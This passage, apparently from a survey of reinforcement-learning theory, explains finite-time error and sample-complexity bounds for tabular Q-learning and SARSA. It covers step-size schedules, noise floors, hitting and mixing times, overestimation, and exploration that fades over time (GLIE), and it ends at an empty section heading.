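The slower term comes from the proof technique, which bounds the table above and below by two simpler processes and then bounds the gap between them. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) avoids this term with an exact description of the error. The update uses the largest entry in the next state. The error of that maximum always lies between the smallest and largest errors among the state's entries, so it is a weighted average of them. Each new error is therefore a weighted sum of old errors, plus α times noise. For the pair (s,a), the weights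 add up to exactly 1−αμ(s,a)(1−γ).

The noise comes from uncertainty about which pair will be updated next and from randomness in the target. The first source fades because an update changes nothing once an entry equals its target, so the error has no floor in a deterministic environment. Random targets create a floor because they keep changing the table even at Q\*.

Visiting an entry rarely slows the decay of its error but need not raise the error floor. With γ = 0 and noise of variance σ², an entry's variance settles at ασ²/(2−α), whether the learner visits it at every step or once in a thousand. Peng (2026) obtains a similar result for discounted Q-learning in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*. For small enough α, the floor is at most of order √(αH³), up to logarithms, with no factor of μ_min. Halving this bound therefore requires dividing α by four, which makes the decay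 about four times slower.

The constants in these bounds are far from realistic. Suppose four pairs have equal frequencies, γ = ½, rewards are no larger than 1 in size, the table starts at zero and α = 0.01. The floor is then about 41 in Lee's 2022 bound and about 14 in the one in *Switching Theory*, although no error in such a table can exceed 4. In the one-entry example of Section 1, the same step size left a typical error of 0.10. To guarantee an accuracy of 1 with H = 10, Peng's theorem needs a step size of the order of 10⁻⁸. These results are useful for showing how the error changes with α, μ_min and H, but not for predicting its size.

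### Half-lives in the five-state row

The decay factor gives a half-life of about ln 2/(αμ_min(1−γ)) steps, the time after which the bound on the starting error has halved. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this is 69.3/μ_min. We can apply it to the five-state row of the previous section, holding the behaviour policy fixed:

| Behaviour policy | Rarest pair's share | Half-life from 1−αμ_min(1−γ) | Half-life from the exact worst-case rate |
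|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1.6% | 4,300 steps | 1,700 steps |
| ε = 0.1, "right" greedy | 0.9% | 7,700 | 6,300 |
| ε = 0.1, "left" greedy | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 230 million | 59 million |

The third column comes from an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may shrink faster. The last column applies a theorem from *Switching Theory* to independent draws with each behaviour policy's long-run frequencies. In the exact description above, the weights can change from step to step as the largest entries change. Lee proves there that the slowest possible long-run decay is the same as for the worst single deterministic policy, whose weights stay fixed. This rate is never slower than 1−αμ_min(1−γ), and one can compute it by linear programming without listing all the policies.

 

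The simple factor is exact when the learner visits every pair equally often. With uneven visits it is pessimistic, because it treats the rarest pair's target as being as wrong as that pair's own entry. The target usually depends on entries for more common pairs, which have already improved. In an example from *Switching Theory* with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, each pair in one state gets 10% of all steps and each pair in the other state gets 40%. The simple factor gives a decay of 0.01α per step, while the exact worst-case decay is 0.0154α per step.

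Even the smaller half-life in the last row is 59 million steps. An actual epsilon-greedy learner would not keep "left" as its greedy action for that long, because its behaviour would change with its Q-table. Lee's 2022 analysis excludes epsilon-greedy exploration for this reason, and Nanda and Chen prove rates only for a smoothed version of it.

### Why overestimates can fade more slowly

The worst-case rate covers every policy that the table might favour, but underestimates do not need such a cautious bound. The maximum in the Q-learning target is at least as large as the entry for the truly best action, so an underestimate can be no worse than if the learner always used that entry. A single optimal policy is therefore enough to bound how fast underestimates shrink. Overestimates can come from any action, because the maximum can select any entry that is too high.

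In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derives separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for overestimates can decay more slowly. For example, suppose a single state has two actions, a and b, that both lead back to it. Action a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0, so with γ = 0.9 the correct Q-values are 10 and 9. The learner takes a on 90% of steps and b on 10%, with step size α = 0.1.

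If both entries start at 0, the entry for a soon becomes the larger one. Its updates then use its own value and happen often, so the largest error falls below 1 after about 400 steps on average. If both start at 20, the entry for b stays larger for a long time, because the learner seldom updates it and each update lowers it by only 1%. This also keeps the entry for a too high. The largest error now takes about 700 steps to fall below 1, although it started at nearly the same size.

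The guaranteed half-lives are further apart, at about 77 steps for underestimates and 690 for overestimates. These are upper bounds, so a particular run may not show the difference. Lee did observe it in a standard example of overestimation from Sutton and Barto's textbook, where the positive errors, averaged over ten runs, stayed larger for longer than the negative ones.

This affects the optimistic starting tables of the previous section, which start every entry on the side where the guaranteed decay is slower.

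### Mixing time and hitting time

The averaged factor relies on independent draws, but a learner moving through an environment visits pairs in an order that depends on where it has been. Two quantities describe how much this dependence matters. The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the learner's position is nearly independent of its starting point, meaning that from any start, the distribution over pairs is within a total variation distance of ¼ of the long-run distribution. The *hitting time* of a pair is the expected number of steps to reach it, and h is again the largest hitting time between any two pairs.

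Most bounds for single runs use the mixing time. The one in *Switching Theory* has a noise term that grows in proportion to it, and it does not cover periodic chains, which never mix. Peng uses the hitting time instead. Peng's Proposition 5.3 concerns the evaluation of one fixed policy with a constant step size of at most 1/H. Let Φ be the largest share of the starting error that remains in any entry after T steps, and let

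$$B = 8\left(\frac{H}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} + h\right),$$

rounded up. For d pairs and any threshold x between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\Phi > x) \;\le\; \frac{d}{\mu_{\min}\,x}\; 2^{-\lfloor T/B\rfloor}.$$

Every B further steps halve the bound on the probability that more than a share x of the starting error remains. The first term in B is the time scale of the averaged factor, apart from a constant. The hitting time is simply added to it. (Peng measures h on the chain run backwards in time; the forward hitting times are at most twice as large.)

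The result carries over to Q-learning with rewards between 0 and 1 and a table that starts at zero, so the initial estimates are too low. With high probability, the estimates never exceed Q\* by more than the noise floor, and they fall below Q\* by at most the floor plus H times Φ, where the fixed policy is now an optimal one.

The proof traces the final table's dependence on its starting values backwards through the run, much like the card game of Watkins and Dayan. A particle starts on one entry of the final table and moves back in time. Each time it reaches a visit to its current entry, with probability 1−α it stays there, with probability αγ it jumps to the entry that the target used, and with probability α(1−γ) it disappears. The probability that it survives to the start of the run equals the weight that the final entry puts on the starting table.

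The particle needs about H/α visits before it disappears, and for the rarest pair these are about 1/μ_min steps apart, which gives the first term in B. Each jump could also land on an entry that the run will not reach for up to h steps. There are about H jumps, but Peng shows that these waits add only about h steps in total, rather than Hh, because a long wait after one jump is largely offset by shorter waits after others.

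Peng's two-state example separates the two times. Each state has two identical actions, which the learner picks with equal probability. Either action keeps the learner in its state with probability q, where q is at most ¼, and otherwise moves it to the other state. The learner visits each state-action pair on a quarter of the steps, and the largest hitting time is 4 for every q.

The mixing time grows without limit as q goes to zero, because the learner then alternates between the states almost perfectly and its position can still be guessed from its starting point long afterwards. The mixing time is about 350 steps for q = 0.001 and about 350,000 for q = 10⁻⁶, and for q = 0 the chain never mixes. Yet the learner visits all four pairs just as quickly in every case. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, H/(αμ_min) is 400 steps, and the hitting time adds only 4 steps.

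In the five-state row, the hitting time also hardly matters, because the longest trip takes roughly 1/μ_min steps and the first term in B is H/α = 100 times as long.

It dominates when the learner visits all pairs equally often but only in long separate stretches. If the learner in the two-state example instead crosses to the other state with probability one in a million at each step, each pair still gets a quarter of the steps in the long run, and the averaged factor still gives a half-life of about 277 steps. But the largest hitting time is now about a million steps. After 100,000 steps, 90% of the runs have never left their first state, so their entries for the other state still have their starting values.

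No choice of step size can help with this. Peng proves that, in environments of this kind with every reward equal to 1 and a table that starts at zero, the largest error after T steps is still H, its starting value, with probability at least e^(−8T/h). This holds for every rule that keeps the step size between 0 and 1 and sets it before the outcome is known.

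## How many steps does learning take once the noise is counted?

When rewards are random, the learner has to forget its starting table and also average out the noise in its targets. A constant step size makes these two jobs compete. Take one state with a single action that leads back to it, a reward of 0 or 2 decided by a coin toss, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 10 and the estimate starts at 0. The typical (root mean square) error is:

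| Step size | After 1,000 visits | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.071 |
| 0.0001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

With a step size of 0.1, the error reaches its noise floor early and stays there. A step size of 0.0001 would eventually give a much smaller error, but after 100,000 visits more than a third of the starting error remains.

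### Why accuracy costs 1/ξ²

In this example the floor is about √(5α), so an accuracy of ξ requires a step size of about ξ²/5. The starting error shrinks by a factor of e every 10/α visits, which is then 50/ξ² visits. It has to shrink from 10 to ξ, so the total is about

$$\frac{50}{\xi^2}\,\ln\frac{10}{\xi}.$$

For ξ = 0.1, this means a step size of 0.002 and 23,000 visits. The logarithm comes from keeping the step size constant. The factor 1/ξ² applies to any method, because the error in an average of n noisy rewards is proportional to 1/√n. Here, multiplying the average reward by 10 estimates the value directly and reaches the same accuracy in 10,000 visits.

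With many pairs, forgetting the start takes about H/(αμ_min) steps, as the previous section showed. What remains is to find how the floor depends on the horizon. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A target can then be anywhere between 0 and H, so its standard deviation is at most of order H, and a constant step leaves a random error of order √α·H in the entry. The entry is itself part of other targets, and the Bellman equation can multiply a persistent error by up to H. The floor is then at most of order √α·H². Setting this equal to ξ gives α = ξ²/H⁴ and a total of

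$$\frac{H}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} = \frac{H^5}{\mu_{\min}\,\xi^2}$$

steps, leaving out logarithms.

This estimate is too pessimistic, because the noise can't be large everywhere. The total discounted reward of a run lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². That variance is a discounted sum of the variances of the individual targets, so over a horizon of H steps a typical target has a variance of order H and a standard deviation of order √H instead of H. The floor drops to √(αH³), the right step size becomes ξ²/H³, and the count becomes H⁴/(μ_min ξ²). Peng proves the variance bound for every fixed policy at once, which is necessary because a noisy table may lead to the wrong policy.

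### Three bounds for a single run

The published bounds followed the same path. All three below concern a fixed behaviour policy, a constant step size and one unbroken run that starts from a table of zeros, and all leave out logarithms and constants:

| Bound | Steps to reach accuracy ξ |
|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* | H⁵/(μ_min ξ²) + H·t_mix/μ_min |
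| Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* | H⁴/(μ_min ξ²) + H·t_mix/μ_min |
| Peng (2026) | H⁴/(μ_min ξ²) + h |

Here t_mix is the mixing time and h the largest hitting time, both from the previous section. The first term comes from averaging out the noise. The rarest pair needs H⁴/ξ² visits (H⁵/ξ² in the oldest bound) and gets one every 1/μ_min steps on average. The dependence on 1/μ_min can't be improved in general, because when visits are even, 1/μ_min is the number of pairs, and every method needs data in proportion to that.

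The second term is the time before a single run begins to look like a fair sample of the environment, and it does not grow as ξ shrinks. According to Li, Wei and colleagues, if t_mix is below about H⁴/ξ², Q-learning on a single run needs no more data than it would with independent draws. The best earlier bound, from *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and $Q$-Learning*, multiplied the mixing time by the number of steps needed for averaging, so slow mixing increased the number of steps needed for every improvement in accuracy.

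Peng's two-state example from the previous section, in which every pair gets a quarter of the steps, shows how much the start-up term can matter. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the three formulas give:

| | Crosses to the other state half the time | Almost always crosses (stays once in a million steps) | Almost never crosses (once in a million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues | 400,000 | 14.3 million | 14.3 million |
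| Li, Cai and colleagues | 40,000 | 13.9 million | 13.9 million |
| Peng | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1.04 million |

The mixing time is about 350,000 steps in the last two columns, but the largest hitting time is 4 steps in the middle column and about a million in the last. For ξ = 0.1, the averaging terms are a hundred times larger, while Peng's bound for the last column rises only from about 1 million to 5 million.

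These numbers can be used to rank the bounds but not to predict how long learning takes. With the constants and logarithms included, the condition in Peng's proof requires roughly 700 billion steps in the first column for an error of at most 1 with 95% probability.

### What the learner cannot avoid

The hitting time has to appear in some form because of the lower bound from the previous section, e^(−8T/h), on the chance that the largest error has not moved after T steps. To keep this chance at or below δ, the learner needs at least

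$$T \ge \frac{h}{8}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

steps. For h of one million and δ = 5%, that is 374,000. The actual wait in the last column of the table is longer, about 3 million steps, since the learner leaves its state only once in a million steps. Peng constructs such an environment, with two states and two actions, for every μ_min up to ¼ and every h of at least 1/μ_min. For the smallest values of h, the obstacle is an action the behaviour policy rarely picks, and for larger ones it is a state the learner rarely leaves.

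The factor H⁴ is specific to Q-learning. No method can do better than H³/ξ² samples per pair in the worst case, and methods that estimate the transition probabilities and then solve the Bellman equation reach this limit. Li, Cai and colleagues proved that TD evaluation of a fixed policy also reaches it with synchronous updating. They constructed an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs on the order of H⁴/ξ² synchronous updates.

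The extra factor of H comes from overestimation. Suppose the single state in the first example has a second action identical to the first, and a simulator updates both entries at every step with α = 0.01. The two entries fluctuate separately, and the target always uses the higher one, so it is too high on average. This excess is only about 0.04, but it feeds back into both entries at every update, so they end up 0.36 too high on average with γ = 0.9 and 4.0 too high with γ = 0.99.

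With only one action, there is no choice to make, and the errors average to zero. Their typical size is 0.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.71 for γ = 0.99. A tenfold longer horizon multiplies the fluctuations by about three and the overestimate by eleven. Controlling the overestimate requires a step size smaller by another factor of ten, and so ten times as many samples.

For a single run, the H⁴ lower bound applies only in a narrow range. In Peng's restatement, it covers Q-learning with a constant step size and a table that starts at zero, for γ of at least 0.95 and a sufficiently small μ_min. The number of steps must also exceed H⁷/μ_min, up to logarithms and constants. At that many steps, the mean squared error in the bound is about H⁻³, so the theorem only concerns accuracies finer than roughly H^(−3/2), which is 0.011 for γ = 0.95 and 0.001 for γ = 0.99. It does not establish whether a single run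 of Q-learning also needs a factor of H⁴ to reach an accuracy of 1. Peng's theorem combining both lower bounds further assumes that h is at least 2H/μ_min, so that the hard environment fits within the allowed hitting time.

*Variance reduction* removes the extra factor of H. The learner freezes a copy of its table and uses a batch of data to estimate accurately what a full sweep would do to that copy. It then corrects each new target using the frozen copy's target for the same transition. Most of the noise is common to both targets and cancels, and more of it cancels when the two tables are closer. Li, Wei and colleagues prove that for ξ up to 1 this reduces the averaging term to H³/(μ_min ξ²) on a single run, with the start-up term H·t_mix/μ_min unchanged. For γ = 0.99, H³ means a hundred times less data than H⁴, ignoring constants.

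The drawback is additional tables and a more complicated algorithm. Methods that estimate the transition probabilities must store many more numbers, up to one for each combination of state-action pair and possible next state. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether methods that don't store a model can be optimal for every sample size.

### Step sizes that shrink

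A shrinking step size removes the need to fix ξ in advance, but the obvious schedule, a step of 1/n at the nth visit, is very slow for γ = 0.9, as Section 1 showed. In the one-state example, its typical error is still 3.0 after 100,000 visits, while a constant step of 0.1 gives a smaller typical error after 1,000 visits.

Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, gave an early rate for the whole table. He assumed that each step draws its pair independently from a fixed distribution, that rewards are bounded, and that the step sizes are 1/n on a local clock. With R for the smallest visiting probability divided by the largest, the error is then at most of order

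$$t^{-R(1-\gamma)} \quad\text{if } R(1-\gamma)<\tfrac12,$$

and otherwise of order √(ln ln t / t), with probability one. For γ = 0.9 and perfectly even visits, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. If the commonest pair is ten times as frequent as the rarest, the exponent is 0.01, and halving the bound takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

The dependence on R appears to be an artifact of the proof. The proof counts rounds in which the learner updates every pair, so the rarest pair sets the length of a round. It then uses the smallest step size in each round, which belongs to the most visited pair. But when each pair's step size depends on its own visit count, rarely visited pairs take larger steps. A pair visited with probability p is updated on a fraction p of the steps, with a step size of about 1/(pt), so its entry moves at an average speed of about 1/t whatever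 p is. In the long run the exponent should therefore be 1−γ even when visits are uneven. Szepesvári says that the bound is not tight. The one-state example shows that the slow rate t^(−(1−γ)) does still occur.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, turned this into a statement about the amount of data. With steps of 1/t, the time to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially in H, and they give an example in which this is unavoidable. With steps of 1/t^ω, where ω lies between ½ and 1, it grows only polynomially. For a simulator, their bounds per pair are, in the form in which Li, Cai and colleagues list them,

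$$2^{H}\,\frac{H^4}{\xi^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\frac{H^4}{\xi^2}\Big)^{1/\omega} + H^{1/(1-\omega)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁴⁰ samples per pair for the step size 1/t and 3 × 10¹² for ω = 0.8. Setting ω = 0.8 gives the best dependence on H. A larger ω averages out noise better but removes the effect of the initial estimates more slowly. This second effect appears in the term H^(1/(1−ω)), which is H¹⁰ at ω = 0.9.

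A small change fixes the slow convergence of the 1/n schedule. If the step size at the nth visit is 1/(1+(1−γ)n), the share of the starting error left in the one-state example is exactly 1/(1+(1−γ)n). For γ = 0.9, this share falls to a tenth after 90 visits, whereas the 1/n schedule needs about five billion. The new schedule also gives every past reward the same weight, so it averages the noise as well as a plain mean. Li, Cai and colleagues prove that this *rescaled linear* schedule needs H⁴/ξ² samples per pair in the synchronous case, the same order as the best constant step.

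The 2026 paper *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* studies a schedule popular for training neural networks, in which the step size falls linearly to zero over a run whose length n is fixed beforehand. For synchronous Q-learning, the paper proves that the starting error shrinks exponentially in n, whereas with steps of 1/t^ω it shrinks only like e^(−c·n^(1−ω)) for some constant c.

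The remaining random error falls only like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−0.4) for steps of 1/t^0.8. This is because the last stretch in which the schedule can still change the table noticeably is about √n steps long, and the step size at its start is still of order 1/√n. The paper also analyses steps that fall to zero like a higher power ν of the remaining time. Their random error falls like n^(−ν/(2(ν+1))), which approaches n^(−1/2) as ν grows. The constants in the bound also grow with ν, so the value of ν that minimises the bound increases extremely slowly with n.

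In the one-state example, the schedules compare as follows:

| Step size at visit k of n | Error after n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 1/k^0.8 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 × (1 − k/n) | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1/(1 + 0.1k) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Best constant for each n | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.059 |

The straight-line schedule has a much smaller error than 1/k^0.8 on short runs, but a larger one after about 100,000 visits. The example favors the rescaled schedule because the error here shrinks at exactly the rate 1−γ for which that schedule is designed. The example also involves no maximum, so it doesn't include the overestimation that taking a maximum can cause.

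### Rates for a single run on a global clock

All of these schedules count visits to the pair or use a simulator. For a global clock and a single run, *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves the best almost sure convergence rate. Its theorem covers any update whose average is a contraction in an arbitrary norm, with data from a Markov chain. For steps proportional to 1/n^ω with ω between ½ and 1, the squared error falls faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below 2ω−1. With ω = 0.8, the error in a single run falls almost like n^(−0.3). This is somewhat weaker than the same paper's bound of n^(−0.4) for the average over runs, and the paper leaves open whether the single-run rate can be improved. The best previous result of this kind held only for ω above ⅔ and gave about n^(−0.1) for ω = 0.8.

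For steps of α/(n+1), ζ can be anything below the smaller of 1 and 2α(1−κ), where κ is the contraction factor of the average update. The paper applies this result to TD methods. For Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy, the averaged operator of the previous section gives 1−κ = μ_min(1−γ). With four equally frequent pairs, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the squared error is guaranteed to fall only like n^(−0.05). At that rate, halving the error takes about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, times as many steps. The full rate, with ζ close to 1, requires α to be at least H/(2μ_min), which is 20 here and about 310 for the five-state row under uniform choice. With α this large, the denominator also needs a larger offset to keep the first steps from exceeding 1. Choosing α therefore requires a rough value of μ_min, as with the global schedule in Section 1.

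### Setting the step from visit counts

Li, Wei and colleagues estimate μ_min by dividing the smallest visit count over all state-action pairs by the number of steps so far. They change the estimate only when it is off by a factor of three or more. The step size follows a rescaled 1/t schedule based on this estimate, rounded so that it stays constant for long stretches, and the output is the table from the end of the last complete stretch. This method reaches their H⁵ bound and does not require the mixing time, μ_min or the target accuracy as inputs.

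Peng's rule is simpler to describe and reaches the H⁴ bound. Fix a budget of 2n steps. During the first n steps, the pilot run, only count visits. Let M be the smallest count of any pair, or 1 if some pair has none. Then start Q-learning from a table of zeros, run it for the remaining n steps with the constant step size

$$\hat\alpha = \min\left\{\frac1H,\; \frac{A\,H\,\ell}{M}\right\}, \qquad \ell = \ln\!\big(16\,d\,H\,(n+8)^2\big),$$

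and return the final table. Here d is the number of pairs and A = 2¹⁸ = 262,144.

The formula follows from the trade-off at the start of this section. During the second run, the rarest pair should again get about M visits. Each visit multiplies the starting error by 1−α/H, so after M visits a share of about e^(−αM/H) remains. A step size of Hℓ/M makes this share negligible, and a larger one would only raise the noise floor. The rule does not need ξ, because it picks the smallest step size that makes the starting error negligible within the budget, and that step size determines the accuracy. The worst-case error is of order H²/√M, up to logarithms.

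The constant A makes the published rule unusable at ordinary scales. With four equally frequent pairs and γ = 0.9, the formula gives its maximum step size of 0.1 until the rarest pair has about 1.3 billion visits, which takes a pilot run of more than five billion steps. With A = 1 and a pilot run of a million steps, it would give a step size of 0.0014, which by the calculation above leaves about 10⁻¹⁵ of the starting error. No theorem covers A = 1, but it is a sensible place to start.

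Using the pilot run more cleverly to choose a fixed step size would not remove the factor H⁴. Peng extends the lower bound for constant steps to any step size that the learner computes from the pilot data, including its rewards, and then keeps fixed. The extension holds only for the same narrow range of parameters, and it does not cover rules that keep adjusting the step size during learning. Whether a single uninterrupted run of Q-learning with shrinking steps can match Peng's bound is still an open question.

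Large counts for every pair are good evidence about μ_min. Peng shows that every pair's observed share of visits is within a factor of two of its true share, except with probability at most 4d·e^(−n/(96(1+h))). This bound depends on the hitting time h, which the counts do not reveal. Suppose the learner in the two-state example crosses once in a million steps on average, and in a pilot run of a million steps it crosses exactly halfway. Each of the four counts is then about 250,000, just as it would be if the learner crossed at every other step. In a second run of the same length, the learner has a 37% chance of never crossing. If it never crosses, the entries for the other state stay at zero, because the second run does not reuse anything from the pilot.

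A count of zero is ambiguous in another way, because the pair may be rare or the learner may be unable to reach it. From counts alone, the only way to find out is to wait longer. Counts also measure only visits, not outcomes, so even a large count does not rule out the missing next states described in Section 2.

The pilot run predicts the second run only if the behaviour policy stays the same. In the five-state row with ε = 0.1, the rarest pair's share grows 30,000-fold when the greedy action changes from "left" to "right". Without its cap, a step size set from the earlier counts would then be too large by the same factor.

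## What changes when the exploring policy follows the estimates or explores less and less?

The sample bounds in the previous section assume a fixed behaviour policy. But an epsilon-greedy learner's policy changes whenever an update changes which action has the highest estimated value in some state. Many learners also lower ε over time to waste fewer steps on bad actions.

### Exact estimates, imperfect behaviour

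Suppose ε stays fixed at 0.1 in the two-state example, where the best plan is to get to B and stay there. The environment is communicating and exploration is persistent, so Q-learning converges to Q\* under the usual step-size conditions, but the learner's behaviour never becomes optimal. It keeps picking the wrong action on 5% of its steps, so it spends 95% of its time in B and earns an average of 0.90 per step, compared with 1 for always staying in B.

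SARSA learns the value of this imperfect behaviour because its target uses the action the learner actually takes next. Its four entries converge to 0.45, 0.93, 1.93 and 0.45, slightly below the Q\* values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5. The highest-valued actions are the same in both tables here, but they can differ in other environments.

Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions, l and r, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.9. If the learner never explores, r is the better action in state y, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. But r is a bad action in state z, and a learner that explores will sometimes take r there. When half of all actions are exploratory, l becomes the better action in y, with a value of 58.8 against 58.6 for r.

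A smaller example shows where such a switch happens. In a base state, both actions give a reward of 1. "Left" stays in the base state and "right" leads to a ledge. On the ledge, "left" gives 1.5, "right" gives −10, and both lead back to the base. A learner that never explores should keep going to the ledge, since it gets 1.5 there instead of 1. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the −10 action on a fraction ε/2 of its visits to the ledge, so its average reward there is 1.5 − 11.5 × ε/2. This falls below 1, the reward for staying in the base state, once ε exceeds 0.087.

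With ε = 0.1, Q-learning still prefers "right" in the base state, and the learner earns 0.963 per step. SARSA learns to prefer "left" and earns 0.996. If both stop exploring and act greedily on their tables, the Q-learner earns 1.25 per step and the SARSA learner only 1. The better rule therefore depends on whether the learner will keep exploring after training.

### What SARSA converges to under persistent exploration

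Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA converges for a class of persistent policies that choose actions only by the rank of their entries in each state. The learner takes the action with the largest entry with probability p₁, the second largest with probability p₂, and so on, where the probabilities are fixed and a lower-ranked action never has a higher one. Epsilon-greedy exploration belongs to this class, but Boltzmann exploration does not, because it also uses the sizes of the entries.

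For such a policy, SARSA converges with probability one to the table that solves

$$\bar Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_i p_i\,\bar Q_{(i)}(s'),$$

where Q̄₍ᵢ₎(s′) is the ith largest entry in state s′. For epsilon-greedy exploration, the inner sum is (1−ε) times the largest entry plus ε times the average entry. The other conditions are those of the classical theorem for Q-learning.

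The inner sum does not jump when two entries swap ranks, because they are equal at the moment they cross. The ith largest items of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching items, and the same bound holds for averages that weight items by rank. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction with factor γ, like the Bellman operator, and the convergence proof for Q-learning still applies.

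Singh and colleagues also show that Q̄ ranks the actions in the best possible way for a learner that must use these probabilities. They prove this by imagining an environment in which each "action" is a complete ranking of the original actions. The best ranking there gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value, the next highest to the second, and so on, and Q̄ satisfies this condition. This is why SARSA finds the better way to behave while exploring in the ledge example.

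They call one feature of this result "somewhat self-contradictory". Step sizes have to shrink to zero, so in the limit the learner keeps exploring but no longer learns from what it finds. A constant step size would let the learner keep adapting to a changing environment, but noise would keep the error in its estimates from shrinking to zero.

### Exploration that fades but never stops

For SARSA to learn Q\*, the learner's behaviour must become greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") if it does this and tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often. They prove that under a GLIE policy, with the other conditions the same as before, SARSA's table converges to Q\* and the learner's behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

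The proof compares SARSA with Q-learning. With epsilon-greedy exploration, SARSA's target is on average lower than Q-learning's by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\big(\text{largest entry} - \text{average entry}\big),$$

with both entries taken in the next state. If the table stays bounded, this difference goes to zero with ε, and a contraction still converges when its updates contain an error that goes to zero. To show that the table stays bounded, the proof runs two versions of Q-learning that update the same pairs in the same order as SARSA, one with the maximum in its target and one with the minimum. SARSA's entries always lie between theirs.

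Q-learning's estimates converge even if the policy never becomes greedy, but a GLIE policy also makes the learner's behaviour optimal in the limit. Exploration still cannot stop early. If the learner always acts greedily, Q-learning and SARSA make the same updates, and in general neither converges to Q\*.

One GLIE policy is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n at the nth visit to a state, where c lies between 0 and 1. Each action has a probability of at least c/(|A|n) at that visit. These lower bounds sum to infinity over n, so by an extended form of the Borel-Cantelli lemma the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often. In a communicating environment, it visits all states infinitely often.

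The long-run frequency of these tries is nevertheless zero. With c = 0.5 and two actions, the expected number of times that the learner takes a given non-greedy action in its first N visits is

$$\frac14\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right) \approx \frac14\,(\ln N + 0.577).$$

If a learner explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, choosing uniformly among four actions, it tries an action that never has the highest estimate about 3.6 times on average in the first million visits. The next 999 million visits add only 1.7 tries on average. There is a 2.6% chance that the learner never tries the action in the first million visits.

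The effect compounds when several exploratory actions have to follow one another. In the five-state row of Section 4, suppose "left" looks best in every state and the learner uses ε = 0.5/n. Visits to state 2 then grow only like the logarithm of visits to state 1, visits to state 3 like the logarithm of visits to state 2, and so on. Even after a billion steps, the chance that the learner has ever gone right in state 5 is below 1%. With ε fixed at 0.1, it first did so after 3.4 million steps on average.

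Boltzmann exploration can also be GLIE. Singh and colleagues set the temperature at the nth visit to a state to C/ln n, where C is the largest difference between any two action-value estimates in that state. Every action then has a probability of at least 1/(|A|n), which is about the same lower bound as under the epsilon-greedy schedule.

### How fast exploration may fade

The theorem for SARSA assumes that the step sizes for each state-action pair satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. A local clock that counts visits to the pair ensures this, however rare the visits are. If the clock instead counts all visits to the state, the step size for a rarely tried action shrinks between tries. Rokhlin gives a joint condition on exploration and step size for this case.

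Suppose that at the mth visit to a state the step size is α_m and every action has a probability of at least c_m. For epsilon-greedy exploration, c_m is ε_m/|A|. If the learner visits every state infinitely often and

$$\sum_m c_m\,\alpha_m = \infty, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m^2 < \infty,$$

then the step sizes applied to each pair satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions with probability one.

The derivation treats one state-action pair at a time. At the mth visit to the state, the learner takes the action with probability at least c_m and, if it does, updates the pair's entry with step size α_m. Given the past, the expected step size applied to this entry is at least c_m·α_m. By a conditional version of the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the sum of these expected step sizes is infinite exactly when the sum of the actual ones is. The learner takes this action on only some of its visits to the state, so the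 sum of the entry's squared step sizes is at most the sum of all α_m². In a communicating environment, the condition also guarantees infinitely many visits to every state, because if the step sizes are bounded and the sum of c_m·α_m is infinite, the sum of the c_m must be infinite too.

Suppose α_m = m^(−ω) and ε_m = m^(−p), where m is the visit count. The first sum is infinite only if ω + p is at most 1, and the second is finite only if ω is above ½. So p must be below ½, which means ε must fall more slowly than m^(−1/2). For example, p = 0.3 works with any ω above 0.5 and up to 0.7.

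Other step-size schedules barely extend this limit. If ε_m = m^(−1/2), step sizes of 1/(√m · ln m) satisfy both conditions. But by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the first sum is at most the sum of the c_m² times the sum of the α_m². So if the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, as they do for ε_m = m^(−0.6), no schedule on this clock can satisfy both conditions for an action that is never greedy.

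The schedule ε = 0.5/n therefore fails on this clock. With two actions and a step size of 1/n at the nth visit to the state, the weight remaining on the starting value of a never-greedy action is on average

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{4n^2}\right) = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

Rokhlin leaves open what joint condition is needed when the step size depends on a global clock.

### A rate for a policy that moves with the table

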